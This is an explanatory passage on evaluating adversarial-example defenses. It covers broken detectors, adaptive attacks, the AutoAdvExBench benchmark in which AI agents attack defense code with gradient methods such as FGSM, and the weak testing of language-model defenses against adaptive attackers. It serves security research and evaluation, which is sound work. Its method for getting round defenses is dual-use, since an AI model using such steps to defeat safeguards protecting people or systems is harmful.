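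Their reply is that a network that can't withstand small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. This is a good reason to test defenses with small changes, but passing such a test doesn't show that a defense is secure, because a network that resists small changes may still fail when someone rotates the picture or covers part of it. The reply also assumes that real attackers can do everything the simulated one can. Many can't set individual pixels, because the classifier gets its images from a camera, and Biggio and Roli note that attackers can sometimes only add features to a malicious program, not remove them. A successful attack on pixels therefore shows that a network has a weakness, but not that a particular attacker could exploit it.

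Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that researchers state whether they are studying a real security problem or a simplified one that might improve scientific understanding. For the simplified problem, small-distortion limits let everyone measure the same thing. They consider robustness within these limits necessary but not sufficient for security.

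A defense can also be worth having if it only makes attacks require more work. Locks and spam filters work this way, and Barreno and colleagues analyzed in 2006 how much work an attacker must do. Biggio and Roli add that reacting to observed attacks, for instance by retraining a spam filter on new messages, can be more practical than trying to prevent every future one. This is reasonable when a single failure does little harm and the defender can update the system quickly.

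The ten detectors did little to make attacks harder. Carlini and Wagner found that five did not increase robustness, three increased it slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets. An experiment can't establish the minimum effort an attack requires, only the effort required by the best attack anyone has tried. That effort tends to fall, since a researcher may need weeks to design a loss function, but anyone can run the code once it is public. A designer who says that a defense makes attacks harder should therefore say how much harder, for which attacker, and compared with what.

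### Whether testing improved

Designers kept publishing defenses that failed under closer study. *AutoAdvExBench* lists papers that broke eight defenses in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022, and counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses later shown to be ineffective. The 2018 paper, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, found that many defenses, like distillation, still obstructed the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

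By 2020, designers had accepted that they should test their defenses against an attacker who knows how they work, but they still found it hard to carry out such attacks well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) reports that the designers of the thirteen defenses broken that year had tried attacks of this kind, but that the attacks were incomplete.

These counts don't measure what share of defenses fail, because attackers choose their targets and may prefer defenses that look weak. Carlini and colleagues add that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to collect several defenses that share a flaw. Their search for defenses found 1,652 candidate papers, although some probably concern other topics. Most published defenses have probably never been independently attacked.

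Rando and colleagues judge that robustness to small changes remains "largely unsolved" and that many evaluations still lack rigor. They support the second claim with papers from 2017 to 2020, which can't show whether testing has improved since. Several detection papers from 2025 and 2026 test against informed attackers, so at least part of the advice has become common practice, though the attacks they use may still be too weak.

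AI agents could make independent tests of defenses much cheaper. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a defense's code and 1,000 images, and counts the defense as broken if the agent's changes to the images cut its accuracy to less than half. The agent follows the same steps as a person. It runs the defense, makes it differentiable to get gradients, checks with FGSM that the gradients are useful, and then repeats the FGSM step many times. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on real research code got 31 of 51 defenses running, obtained gradients for 22, produced a working FGSM attack on 13, and broke 11. Most of its failures came before it had attacked anything. Agents cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defense.

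In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the defenses in real research code and 87% of those that teachers had rewritten as exercises. The difference suggests that disorganized code was a large part of the difficulty. The scores come from 2024 and 2025 models, so current agents can probably do better. A perfect score may be impossible because some defenses may be robust within the benchmark's limits. Carlini and colleagues caution that breaking a defense in the benchmark doesn't prove the original is insecure, since they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

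*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes testing of language model defenses against adaptive attackers as "strictly worse" than such testing was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that fixed tests often overstate how well these defenses work, although some of the defenses hold up against an adaptive attack.
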